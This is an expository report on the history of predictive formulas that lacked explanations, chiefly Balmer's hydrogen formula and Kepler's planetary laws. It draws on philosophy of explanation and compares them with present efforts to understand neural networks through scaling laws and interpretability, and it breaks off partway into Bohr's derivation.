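# Accurate but Unexplained Formulas: What Their History Suggests about Understanding Neural Networks

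## What is an unexplained formula?

An unexplained formula gives right answers, although nobody can say why. Glowing hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths, and by 1885 physicists had measured four of them very precisely. That year Johann Jakob Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, published a formula for them in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*. He multiplied a single number, 3645.6 ten-millionths of a millimetre, by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8, which are the values of m²/(m² − 4) for m = 3, 4, 5 and 6. The results matched all four measured wavelengths to within about one part in 40,000. Balmer could not give a physical reason for the fractions or the number.

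In this report, a predictive regularity is any formula, pattern or method that gives accurate answers, whether or not anyone knows why it works. Scientists later derived some of these regularities from new theory, found others to be coincidences, and have still not explained the rest. Neural networks, the systems behind current artificial intelligence, have made the subject topical again because engineers can often predict how a network will perform while understanding little of what goes on inside it. A popular view is that the field lacks the right formalism, meaning a system of mathematical objects and rules for describing a subject and making calculations about it, as calculus is for motion. How long did earlier regularities stay unexplained, what led to their explanations, and does that history support the popular view?

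### Prediction, derivation, proof and explanation

A prediction is the formula's answer for a case that wasn't used to build it. A derivation obtains the formula from other statements by calculation. A proof is a derivation from axioms in which every step follows by logic alone, so no exception can turn up later. An explanation gives the reason the formula holds. Any of the other three can exist without one. For example, people can use a falling barometer to predict a storm, but the barometer doesn't explain why the storm occurs.

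The modern debate about explanation starts with the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim. Their *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) treats explanation as deduction from laws. The thing to be explained must follow logically from true, testable statements, including at least one general law that the deduction needs. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, making more room for the mercury, and it rises because the mercury then warms and expands more than the glass did. Laws of thermal expansion, together with facts about the tube, entail both movements. On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened.

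Hempel and Oppenheim's account counts too many derivations as explanations. Given the sun's angle, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole. One can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists this among the standard counterexamples. Hempel and Oppenheim themselves gave a harder one in a footnote. If Kepler's laws of planetary motion are joined to Boyle's law of gases with the word "and", the joint statement entails Kepler's laws but explains nothing about them. Newton's laws also entail Kepler's laws (very nearly), and people generally accept that derivation as a real explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim had no criterion for telling these derivations apart and left the problem open.

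Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, answered that explanations unify. The kinetic theory treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, and derives from this the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory did only that, Friedman argued, it would replace one brute fact with another. But the same mechanics also yields Graham's law of diffusion and the amounts of heat that gases absorb, so three independent facts reduce to one. Simply conjoining Kepler's laws with Boyle's law achieves no such reduction. Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's way of counting facts and recast unification as the repeated use of a few patterns of derivation. Even so, Newtonian mechanics lets an astronomer calculate today's planetary positions from future ones as simply as future positions from today's, and most people would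 call only the second calculation explanatory.

Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, published in 1984, instead holds that an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that lead up to an event, such as the paths of two billiard balls and their collision. This account handles the flagpole example well, since the flagpole causes its shadow, but it handles gases badly. Nobody can follow the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a complete record of their paths would omit the relevant fact that a vast number of other paths would have produced the same final pressure.

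### Four tests

None of these accounts has won general acceptance. It is possible to take what is useful from them without settling the dispute. An account of a formula counts as an explanation if it

1. derives the formula from assumptions that nobody fitted to it;
2. fixes the formula's free constants, meaning the numbers whose values came from fitting data and not from theory;
3. says where the formula fails;
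4. predicts something new.

The assumptions must not be fitted to the formula, because anyone with enough adjustable assumptions can derive almost anything. The formula itself can already be known when the theory appears. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if the evidence is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) discusses Elie Zahar's example, the drift of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had long known about the drift, but Einstein did not use it in constructing general relativity. Critics object that this criterion makes a theory's standing depend on what the theorist was thinking. John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1921 that we should instead ask whether a hypothesis has grounds apart from the data it fits, which other people can check without knowing the author's intentions.

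Fitting a constant is a good way to measure it. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws many times from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each ticket back. The share of black draws gives a well-supported estimate of the share of black tickets in the urn, but it does not explain why the urn has that share. Balmer's 3645.6 was an estimate of this sort. A theory that explains such a number calculates it from quantities that people have measured elsewhere.

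A fitted formula also gives no indication of where it stops working. Balmer had to leave it to observation whether his formula would hold for lines further into the ultraviolet. By contrast, the simplest derivation of the gas laws from kinetic theory ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them, so the laws should become inaccurate in dense gases, where both matter.

New predictions are the most disputed item on the list. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress the ignorant. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes Whewell's view more intuitive. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all hundred in advance and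 gets the first 99 right. Although both predict heads for the hundredth toss, the second person's prediction deserves more trust, because 99 successes suggest a reliable method.

The prediction must concern something the formula could not have predicted by itself. If more cases of the same kind were enough, every formula that fits well would meet this requirement. Balmer's formula, for example, correctly predicted a fifth hydrogen line he had not heard of. The kinetic theory does meet the requirement, because someone who started with only pressure and volume can use it to predict diffusion rates.

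An account may pass some tests and not others. Deriving the form of a formula but leaving its constants free is progress, and can fairly be called a partial explanation. The tests do not require a causal mechanism. Newton gave none for gravity, so a literal reading of Salmon would exclude his theory, the best-known explanation in physics.

### When the formula belongs to mathematics

A pattern among whole numbers can hold in every case anyone has checked and fail in the next. Explaining such a pattern therefore requires a proof, rather than a derivation from assumptions that weren't fitted to the data. The conditions of the theorem state where the formula holds, and the proof has to give the values of any constants in it. Instead of making new predictions, the argument should prove other theorems besides the one it was built for.

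We ask for generality as well as a proof because a proof can show that a theorem is true without showing why. Mathematicians have long complained of such proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* traces the distinction between showing that and showing why to Aristotle, and gives a modern case from Gregory Brumfiel, an algebraic geometer. Some number systems share the algebraic properties of the real numbers, so one can prove a statement for the real numbers and then use a general transfer theorem to extend it to all those systems. Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in a 1979 book because he thought they explained the result only for the real numbers.

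Marc Lange gives a simple example. If a polynomial equation has real coefficients, its non-real solutions come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. One can prove this by algebraic manipulation, or by noting that the rules of complex arithmetic stay the same when i and −i are swapped. Many readers will feel that only the second proof explains why the result is true. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of the object it concerns, and that varying this property produces a family of related theorems. Later philosophers objected that whether a proof explains depends on context, and they found a proof that mathematicians regard as explanatory but that Steiner's criterion excludes. Generality therefore suggests that a proof is explanatory but doesn't guarantee it. Mathematicians agree far more readily on whether a proof is correct than on whether it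 explains, so the date of the first accepted proof is the better one to record.

### Kinds of gap, and how to date them

In this report, "the gap" means the years between the publication of a regularity and its first accepted explanation. During the gap, an empirical formula may lack a theory, as Balmer's did, or a mathematical pattern may lack a proof. A working method may also lack a justification, so that people get right answers from it but cannot say under what conditions it is safe to use. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, the blogger elsiejang1 compares machine learning to steam engines, which ran before thermodynamics, and to livestock breeding, which was practiced before Mendelian genetics.

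The gap is measured from a formula's publication, not its private discovery, to the date when specialists first accept an explanation. For Balmer's hydrogen formula, the gap was 28 years, from 1885 to 1913, when Niels Bohr's theory of the atom ended what Spectroscopy describes as a mystery. Balmer had died in 1898, according to the Linda Hall Library. Physicists then replaced Bohr's theory with quantum mechanics, from which they derived the formula again in 1926, so hydrogen also has a second end date, which gives a gap of 41 years.

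The second date matters because Hempel and Oppenheim argued that an account refuted by later evidence was never an explanation. This standard is strict, but a rule that recorded only first acceptance would include accounts that later proved wrong. A gap therefore counts as closed only when an explanation passes the four tests and has survived later work. Deciding when an explanation was accepted is still a judgement, and the starting year can be one too for methods that spread by word of mouth.

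### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Its basic units, the neurons, sit in layers. Each neuron takes in some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation, and the next layer takes it as input. The network learns its weights (b counts as one) during training, and they stay fixed when people use it. It computes its activations from each input, so they change with the input. Language models add other operations, but the same distinction between weights and activations applies.

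Training starts from random weights. A further function, the loss L, measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model it is large when the model gave low probability to the word that actually came next. Writing θ for all the weights together, the simplest training rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The rule moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate η, and repeats this a huge number of times. Nobody decides along the way what any particular neuron should do.

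*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value in this procedure, and argues that the obstacle to understanding is complexity, not opacity. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen) observes that a physicist's equations may fail to match the material object, whereas a network is software, so its equations are the object. But a network may have trillions of weights inside deeply nested nonlinear functions, and its training data are too messy for the clean assumptions that theorems need.

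Salmon's difficulty with gases also arises for neural networks, except that a complete record of a network's computation is available. An engineer could print every multiplication behind a chatbot's answer. The printout would trace the whole process but wouldn't show which numbers mattered or which changes would have produced a different answer.

A neural network's performance can be very regular. A scaling law predicts a network's error from its size, amount of training data or computing budget, and typically appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Nguyen cautions that most such regularities hold only in settings close to those where researchers found them, so they apply far less widely than the law of gravitation.

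Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, connect it to the philosophical idea of a mechanism, which is a set of parts and activities organised to produce a behaviour. The first problem is finding the parts. Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but they often have no single role. elsiejang1 describes neurons in image classifiers that responded to cat faces, cat legs and car grilles alike.

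The leading hypothesis about this is superposition. The activations of a layer of 100 neurons are 100 numbers, which together specify a point in a 100-dimensional space. A network could represent more than 100 properties of its inputs by giving each one a direction in that space, nearly at right angles to the others. Each neuron would then help represent several properties. Researchers call such a property a feature, though they have no agreed formal definition. As Williams and colleagues complain, researchers also use the word for the thing inside the network that represents the property. It is better to use it only for the property itself.

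To test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour, researchers change the direction and observe the result. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic strengthened a direction in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began bringing up the bridge unprompted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the direction changed the behaviour. But it covers only one feature, and a list of features does not yet explain how the network computes with them.

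Simon and colleagues want a different kind of theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, which they propose to call learning mechanics. They liken it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Their seven requirements for the theory overlap a good deal with the four tests. It should start from first principles, make predictions that experiments can check, and be explicit about where it stops applying. None of the seven is specifically about free constants, although Simon and colleagues hope to reduce the trial and error by which engineers now choose settings such as the learning rate. They also ask that the theory be intuitive and useful, which is reasonable, but an explanation need not be either. As Friedman observed, the facts that explain something may be as strange as those of quantum mechanics.

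## How were Kepler's laws explained?

In the early seventeenth century the German astronomer Johannes Kepler published three rules for the motion of the planets, which people later came to call laws:

- Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus (1609).
- The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun (1609).
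- The square of a planet's period T, the time it takes to go round once, is proportional to the cube of its mean distance a from the Sun (1619). This is usually called Kepler's third law.

An ellipse is an oval with two points inside it, the foci, whose distances to any point on the curve add up to the same total. Isaac Newton derived all three laws from a force of gravity in his *Principia* of 1687, 78 years after Kepler published the ellipse and area laws and 68 years after he published the third.

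### Eight arcminutes

Kepler worked from the observations of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who measured the positions of planets to within about two arcminutes without a telescope. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty arcminutes wide. The best tables of the time sometimes misplaced Mars by more than four degrees.

Kepler began with a traditional model of Mars, in which the planet moved on a circle with the Sun to one side of the centre and the equant on the other. The equant was the point from which the planet would seem to move at a constant rate. According to Tufts University's lecture notes *Kepler’s Astronomia Nova* (2014), he had no direct way to solve for the model's four unknowns from four observations, so he guessed and corrected through seventy trials. When he checked the result against eight other observations, the average error was about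 50 arcseconds and the largest was 2 arcminutes and 12 arcseconds.

The model gave the direction of Mars from the Sun as accurately as Tycho could measure it, but it was wrong. It put the centre of the circle a little over 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant, while the distances Kepler triangulated put it about halfway. A modern refit in Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) gives much the same result. A 5:3 split of the Sun-equant distance, close to Kepler's, fits the directions best, but a different split fits the latitudes better.

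When Kepler moved the centre to the halfway point, the predicted directions were off by up to eight arcminutes. *Kepler's Discovery* notes that Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy of no better than ten arcminutes, so an earlier astronomer would have been satisfied. Kepler trusted Tycho's data too much to ignore the error. He wrote that "those eight minutes pointed the road to a complete reformation in astronomy", as translated in Case Western Reserve University's *Kepler Applies the Scientific Method*.

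Kepler first gave up the equant and supposed instead that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. This made the calculations very long, so he used the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet as a shortcut. The area law began as an approximation to a different rule. Combined with a circular orbit for Mars, it gave errors of +8'21" an eighth of the way round and −8'1" three-eighths of the way round. A narrower oval gave errors of nearly the same size in the opposite direction. An ellipse midway between the two curves removed the errors. This ellipse is only 0.43 percent narrower than it is long.

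The third law was a simpler kind of discovery. Kepler had been looking for a link between the sizes and speeds of the orbits since 1596, and on 8 March 1618 he found a pattern that fitted all six known planets. His own figures for three of them, converted into years and Earth distances, are:

| Planet | a | T | a³ | T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 3.540 | 3.537 |
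| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.862 | 140.6 | 140.7 |

The last two columns agree to better than 0.1 percent. Like Balmer's fractions, the pattern came with no reason for its exponents.

Over the next seventy years, many astronomers doubted that Kepler's laws were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* reports that Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits with about the same accuracy, and that only two used the area law. The area law was unpopular because finding a planet's place at a given time meant solving an equation by repeated approximation. Even the positions Kepler calculated were sometimes off by a quarter of the Moon's width. An explanation would therefore have to show which formula was worth keeping, as well as why it worked.

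### Explanations before Newton

Kepler's own explanation was that the Sun rotates and sends out a magnetic influence that pushes the planets around with it. He thought that this push weakens in proportion to distance. He also thought that magnetic fibres inside each planet made the Sun attract it on one half of its orbit and repel it on the other, which turned the circle into an ellipse.

His account of the third law shows what was wrong with this. According to Tufts University's *Kepler’s Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), he took a planet's period to be proportional to

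(length of path × quantity of matter) / (strength of the push × volume)

The length of a planet's orbit grows as its distance r from the Sun, and the Sun's push falls as 1/r, so the period should grow as r² times the planet's density. The third law requires r to the power 3/2, so Kepler supposed that God had given the planets densities that fall as 1/√r. Nobody had measured those densities. Kepler chose them to fit the formula, which added a free constant for every planet, so his account fails the first two tests.

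Kepler's explanation did make predictions about the planets' densities, although nobody could check them at the time. It implied that Jupiter is 44 percent as dense as the Earth, and the modern figure is 24 percent. It also implied that Mercury is 1.6 times as dense as the Earth, but Mercury is slightly less dense than the Earth. Kepler deserves more credit on the remaining test. He expected his laws to fail slightly because the planets disturb one another, and he tried to derive the Moon's irregular motion from the same magnetic forces. But he could not calculate how the planets disturb one another, and his results for the Moon were much less accurate than his results for Mars.

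René Descartes proposed in 1644 that space is full of fluid matter and that a vortex of this matter carries the planets around the Sun. Many people liked this theory because in it bodies act on each other only by contact. But Descartes did not derive any of Kepler's laws from it, so it failed the first test and had no constants to fix. He also held that the orbits keep changing as the vortices change. The theory could therefore accommodate almost any irregularity and could not be used to predict where a formula would fail.

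Gottfried Leibniz produced a better vortex theory in 1689, after the *Principia* appeared, and it gave an inverse-square attraction. However, he assumed that the fluid circulates at a speed inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun, which is the area law in another form.

### The inverse square from the third law

The third law gives the strength of the Sun's pull quite easily if we treat the orbits as circles. We need one result about circular motion, which Christiaan Huygens published in 1673. Suppose that a body moves at speed v on a circle of radius r. In a very short time t it would travel a distance vt along a straight line, and over that distance the circle curves away from the line by about (vt)²/2r. A body with constant acceleration A falls ½At² in the same time. If the two are equal, A = v²/r. Then:

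1. v = 2πr/T, because the planet covers the circumference once in each period.
2. A = v²/r = 4π²r/T², by substitution.
3. T² = kr³, which is the third law, with the same constant k for every planet.
4. A = 4π²r/(kr³) = (4π²/k) × 1/r².

The acceleration towards the Sun falls with the square of the distance. A planet twice as far away feels a quarter of the pull.

Several people in London had got this far by 1684, but they could not work out the path of a planet whose distance from the Sun varies. The only evidence of what happened next is a letter that the astronomer Edmond Halley wrote two years later, which Smith (2014) reads out and discusses in *Priority Dispute Over Inverse Square*. In January 1684 Halley, Christopher Wren and Robert Hooke talked about whether an inverse-square force would produce Kepler's laws. Hooke said that he had a proof but would keep it secret for a while, so that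 others would try and fail. Wren offered a book worth forty shillings to whichever of the other two brought him a proof within two months, but neither did. In August Halley visited Newton in Cambridge and learned that Newton had a proof. Halley received a nine-page tract from him in November.

Hooke still contributed an important insight, that a planet would carry on in a straight line by itself and an attraction towards the Sun only has to bend its path. Kepler had thought that a planet needs a push along its orbit to keep moving. Hooke put his idea to Newton in letters of 1679–80. *On the Invisibility and Impact of Robert Hooke’s Theory of Gravitation* (Guicciardini, 2025) treats this exchange as an example of work that histories of great men leave out. *Hooke’s Memorandum on the development of orbital dynamics* describes how he demonstrated the principle to the Royal Society with a weight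 that hung from the ceiling and moved along a path that also bent around a centre.

When Hooke claimed priority for the inverse-square law in 1686, Newton was furious and threatened to abandon part of the *Principia*. He replied, in a letter transcribed by The Newton Project, that the law already followed from a paper he had registered ten or eleven years earlier. Late in life he dated his first calculation to 1666, but *Newton's Early Thoughts on Planetary Motion* (2009) warns against taking that story at face value. Hooke never produced the proof, whether or not he had the law first. Halley calmed Newton down, persuaded him to publish the whole book and paid for the printing.

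### From force to orbit

Newton's proof of the area law needs only triangles. He imagined the force as a series of sharp tugs towards the Sun, S, at equal intervals of time. Between tugs, the planet moves in a straight line at constant speed. Suppose it goes from A to B in one interval. Without a tug at B, it would continue in the next interval to a point c, with Bc equal to AB. The triangles SAB and SBc then have equal bases and the same height, so their areas are equal.

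The tug at B points towards S, so the planet arrives at another point C instead of c, and the line from c to C is parallel to SB. The triangles SBc and SBC share the base SB and have the same height, so again their areas are equal. The planet therefore sweeps out the same area in the second interval as in the first. As the intervals shrink towards zero, the tugs merge into a continuous force and the broken line becomes a smooth curve.

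The tugs can be of any strength, so any force directed at a fixed centre gives the area law, whether it weakens or grows with distance. Newton also proved the converse, so the area law is evidence that the force on a planet points at the Sun, but not of how the force varies with distance.

For that he used the shape of the orbit. Let P be the planet's position and Q its position a short time t later. Draw the tangent at P, which is the path the planet would take without the force, and mark on it the point R for which QR is parallel to SP. The length QR is then the distance the force has pulled the planet off its straight course, and it is proportional to the force times t². By the area law, t is proportional to the area of the thin triangle SPQ, which is ½ × SP × QT, where QT is the perpendicular from Q to the line SP. So, as Q approaches P,

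force ∝ QR/t² ∝ (1/SP²) × (QR/QT²)

This works for any orbit. If the orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at a focus, QR/QT² approaches 1/L, where L is the width of the ellipse measured through the focus. L is the same wherever the planet is, so the force varies as 1/SP², the inverse square of the distance.

The theory of ellipses and other conic sections was about 1,900 years old and already contained most of the facts Newton needed. But ancient geometry deals with fixed lines and cannot express the strength of a force at an instant. When Q is separate from P, the old theorems show only that L × QR/QT² equals the product of two ratios that are each close to 1. One compares a diameter of the ellipse with the same diameter minus a small piece near P. Newton let Q move into P, so that the piece vanished and both ratios became exactly 1. He opened the book with lemmas about such limits, in which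 two lengths shrink to nothing while their ratio approaches a definite value. Mathematicians did not make this reasoning fully rigorous until the nineteenth century.

Newton's geometry was an early form of calculus, and it was fairly limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it could not represent acceleration as a quantity in its own right, and that the equation F = ma appears nowhere in the *Principia*. Jacob Hermann wrote the law in that form in 1716. The explanation of Kepler's laws therefore required new mathematics, but this was a modest addition to the old, and it would have been useless without Huygens's treatment of circular motion and Hooke's way of dividing up a planet's motion. In Book 2 of the *Principia*, Newton used the same mathematics and much the same method to look for the laws of fluid resistance, but he got only a fitted curve.

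Explaining the ellipse requires arguing in the other direction, from the force to the orbit. Newton stated that an inverse-square force always produces a conic section, meaning an ellipse or, for faster bodies, a parabola or hyperbola. In 1713 he added his reason, that some conic fits any starting position and velocity, and the same force and start cannot lead to two different paths.

Surprisingly, Newton did not use the ellipse as evidence for the inverse square when he came to the real planets. If the centre of force is at the middle of an ellipse and not at a focus, the force must grow in proportion to distance, as it does for Hooke's hanging weight. The planets' orbits are so nearly circular that their foci lie close to the middle, and a slight error about the orbit could mean a large error about the force. He relied instead on the third law and on the fact that the planets' orbits hardly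 rotate. He had proved that if the force varies as the distance to the power n, then for a nearly circular orbit

n = (180/θ)² − 3

where θ is the angle in degrees, seen from the Sun, between the planet's farthest point and its nearest. If θ is 180, the orbit keeps its orientation and n is −2. Any departure from −2 makes the orbit turn a little on every revolution, and over many revolutions astronomers would notice.

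### What the explanation gave beyond the formula

Newton had inferred the inverse-square law partly from Kepler's third law, so using it to explain the third law would have been circular if he had no other evidence for the force. He got evidence that did not depend on the planets from the Moon's motion.

If ordinary weight is the same force that holds the Moon in its orbit, then gravity measured on the ground should give the Moon's acceleration. The Moon is 384,400 km away, which is 60.3 times the Earth's radius, and takes 27.32 days to go round. In modern units:

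- From its orbit: A = 4π²r/T² = 0.00272 m/s².
- From gravity on the ground: 9.81/60.3² = 0.00270 m/s².

They differ by about 1 percent, mainly because the calculation leaves out the Moon's mass. Newton took the distance to be 60 Earth radii and compared the result with Huygens's pendulum measurements of how far a body falls in one second, and he too found close agreement. Huygens had assumed that gravity is uniform and acts along parallel lines, which is false according to Newton's theory, so Newton proved that the resulting error was negligible.

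The Moon test also shows that a pendulum in Paris is enough to calculate k, the free constant in the third law, for bodies orbiting the Earth. The same method does not work for the planets, because their k depends on the mass of the Sun, which nobody could measure separately. Newton could explain what k meant, and he could compare the Sun's mass with Jupiter's by comparing the orbits of the planets with those of Jupiter's moons. But his theory passes the second test only in part, because the planets' k still had to come from their orbits.

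It does much better on the third, because it implies that Kepler's laws are slightly wrong. A planet pulls on the Sun as well, and both move around their common centre of gravity. In modern notation, with M for the Sun's mass, m for the planet's and G for the strength of gravity, the third law becomes

T² = 4π²a³ / G(M + m)

Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, so a³/T² should be about 0.1 percent larger for Jupiter than for a very light planet. Modern measurements show a difference of this size. Kepler could not have seen it because his distance for Jupiter was off by 0.05 percent, which grows to 0.15 percent when cubed.

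The planets also pull on each other, so none of them follows an exact ellipse. Astronomers call these departures perturbations. Newton realised soon after writing his first tract that no planet traces the same orbit twice, and he doubted that anyone could calculate the planets' motions in full. He did calculate some of the Sun's effects on the Moon. He came within 2 percent of the observed rate at which the plane of the Moon's orbit slowly turns, but got only about half the observed rate at which the orbit turns within that plane.

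That missing half was the most serious evidence against the theory for sixty years. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut, who had the more flexible algebraic calculus, at first concluded that gravity needs an extra term in 1/r⁴. He then carried his approximation further and in 1749 found that the inverse-square law gave the right answer after all. Better mathematics perhaps mattered more here than in the original derivation.

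Newton's theory also explained phenomena that Kepler's laws do not cover. He identified the pull of the Moon and Sun as the cause of the tides, though he ignored the Earth's rotation and used the less important component of the force. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a proper theory in the 1770s. Newton had more success with comets. He fitted the comet of 1680–81 with a parabola, and for the comet of 1723 the calculated and observed positions agreed to within one arcminute. The comet of 1682 had an orbit so like that of the comet of 1607 that he and Halley concluded they were the same body, returning about every 75 years. It returned in 1758, after both men had died. Comets were also evidence against vortices, since they cross the solar system at all angles and some travel in the opposite direction to the planets, an argument that persuaded Huygens.

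Newton did not explain why bodies attract each other. In 1713 he wrote that he had not been able to find the reason for gravity's properties, and added, "I do not feign hypotheses." He thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. Huygens accepted the inverse-square force towards the Sun but not a mutual attraction between all particles of matter, and a French reviewer called Newton's book mechanics and asked for physics. These complaints were reasonable, but they concern gravity and not the derivation of Kepler's laws, which works whatever causes the force. Opposition faded in the middle of the eighteenth century, when Clairaut and others resolved remaining problems, although no one had found a mechanism. Einstein's general relativity replaced the force with curved spacetime in 1915, and Newton's law follows from it as an approximation for weak gravity and slow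 speeds.

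## How was the hydrogen spectrum explained?

Between Balmer's paper of 1885 and Bohr's theory of 1913, two other physicists rewrote the formula for the hydrogen lines. This corrected a serious mistake and made the formula much easier to explain.

### Balmer's fractions

Balmer was sixty when he published the formula and had taught at a girls' school since 1859, according to the University of St Andrews' *Johann Jakob Balmer*. He worked from Anders Ångström's measurements of the four lines, and his constant of 3645.6 is in ångströms (Å), each a ten-millionth of a millimetre.

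His fractions, 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8, do not look like a series. But Balmer multiplied the top and bottom of 4/3 and 9/8 by 4, which leaves their values unchanged, and then a pattern appeared:

| Fraction | Calculated (Å) | Measured by Ångström (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 9/5 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 |
| 16/12 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 |
| 25/21 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 |
| 36/32 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 |

The numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator.

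The next fraction, 49/45, gives a fifth line at 3969.65 Å. Balmer had not heard of this line, so he supposed that either the temperature was wrong for producing it or the formula did not hold generally. His colleague Eduard Hagenbach then told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had already measured it and several more lines in the ultraviolet, some of them in the light of white stars. The formula fitted these too, although the measured wavelengths were all slightly shorter than predicted, as if the constant were 3645 instead of 3645.6.

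Balmer also proposed a more general formula. If B is his constant,

λ = B × m²/(m² − n²)

where λ is the wavelength and m and n are whole numbers. The known lines have n = 2. He had some reason to think that n could take other values, because 4/3 and 9/8 in their original form also fit the pattern for n = 1. He noted that nobody had seen any lines with n = 3 and thought that they would need entirely new conditions of temperature and pressure.

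For m = 4 and n = 3, Balmer's general formula gives 16/7 × 3645.6, or 8,333 Å, but the hydrogen line with these numbers is at 18,751 Å. The University of St Andrews biography says that his prediction of further series turned out to be correct, but this is true only of their existence. His wavelengths for them were wrong by a factor of more than two.

### Reciprocal wavelengths

The mistake disappears if we write the formula for 1/λ, the number of waves in a centimetre, which physicists call the wave number. Turning Balmer's original formula upside down gives

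1/λ = (m² − 4)/(B × m²) = (4/B) × (1/2² − 1/m²)

Now call 4/B by a new name, R, and replace the 2 with n:

1/λ = R × (1/n² − 1/m²)

For n = 2 this is the same as Balmer's formula. For other values of n it is different, because Balmer's constant is really 2²/R. When he changed the 2 in his denominator to a 3, he should also have changed B to 3²/R, which is 9/4 times as large. The table compares the two versions, with R = 109,721.6 per centimetre:

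| Numbers | Balmer's version (Å) | Reciprocal version (Å) | Observed (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 3, m = 4 | 8,333 | 18,749 | 18,751 |
| n = 3, m = 5 | 5,696 | 12,817 | 12,818 |

This value of R comes from Johannes Rydberg's *On the Structure of the Line-Spectra of the Chemical Elements* (1890). Rydberg, a Swedish physicist, wanted a formula for every element and had chosen to work with wave numbers. He found that the lines of an element form series, each of which approximately follows

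1/λ = n₀ − R/(m + μ)²

where n₀ and μ are constants for the series, but R is the same for all series and all elements. For lithium's strongest series he used n₀ = 43,487.7 and μ = 0.9596, and calculated a first line at 6704.8 Å against a measured 6705.2. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Robert Rydberg* (2008), he was still checking this formula when he learned of Balmer's, and he saw that Balmer's was a special case.

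Rydberg also noticed that n₀ in one series often equals a term in another, so he suggested a symmetrical formula in which both parts have the form R/(m + μ)². His constants changed regularly from one element to the next, which let him estimate those of gallium from its neighbours without using any measurements of gallium. He calculated a line at 4173.7 Å, which two laboratories had measured at 4170 and 4171 Å. Each element still needed several fitted constants, and Rydberg could not derive the formula from his idea of the atom, which was an analogy with vibrating bodies that produce sound.

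The Swiss physicist Walther Ritz went further in 1908. If every line is a difference between two terms, then adding or subtracting the wave numbers of suitable lines should give the wave number of another line. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, works through the simplest case. The lines that Balmer calculated with 9/5 and 16/12 have the terms

- R/2² − R/3²
- R/2² − R/4²

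Subtracting the upper from the lower leaves R/3² − R/4², the line that Balmer had put at 8,333 Å. This subtraction requires only Ångström's two measured wavelengths, not a value for R, and gives 18,748 Å. Friedrich Paschen wrote to Ritz that he had observed the line. Brackett (1922) writes in *Visible and Infra-Red Radiation of Hydrogen* that it was so faint that Paschen had to set his spectrograph to the position Ritz predicted to see it.

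This rule is called the combination principle. Ritz (1908), in *On a New Law of Series Spectra*, used it to account for nearly all the newly discovered lines of the alkali metals "without the inclusion of any new constant". For one helium line, the calculated and observed wave numbers differed by 0.08 out of about 26,245. But the principle does not determine which combinations occur, and some of the lines it allows do not exist.

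Ritz also proposed an explanation, in which rows of identical tiny magnets inside the atom produced a field that made an electron vibrate at the right frequencies. Each term of the formula depended on the position of one magnetic pole. Like Kepler's planetary densities, the magnets could reproduce a known formula, but there was no separate evidence for them.

### Bohr's derivation

By 1911 Ernest Rutherford had concluded that an atom has a small, heavy, positively charged nucleus with electrons around it. Hydrogen has one electron, which should orbit the nucleus like a planet because electrical attraction, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. But an orbiting charge should constantly give off light, so the electron would lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. Ordinary physics also allows an orbit of any size, so it cannot explain why all hydrogen atoms are alike.

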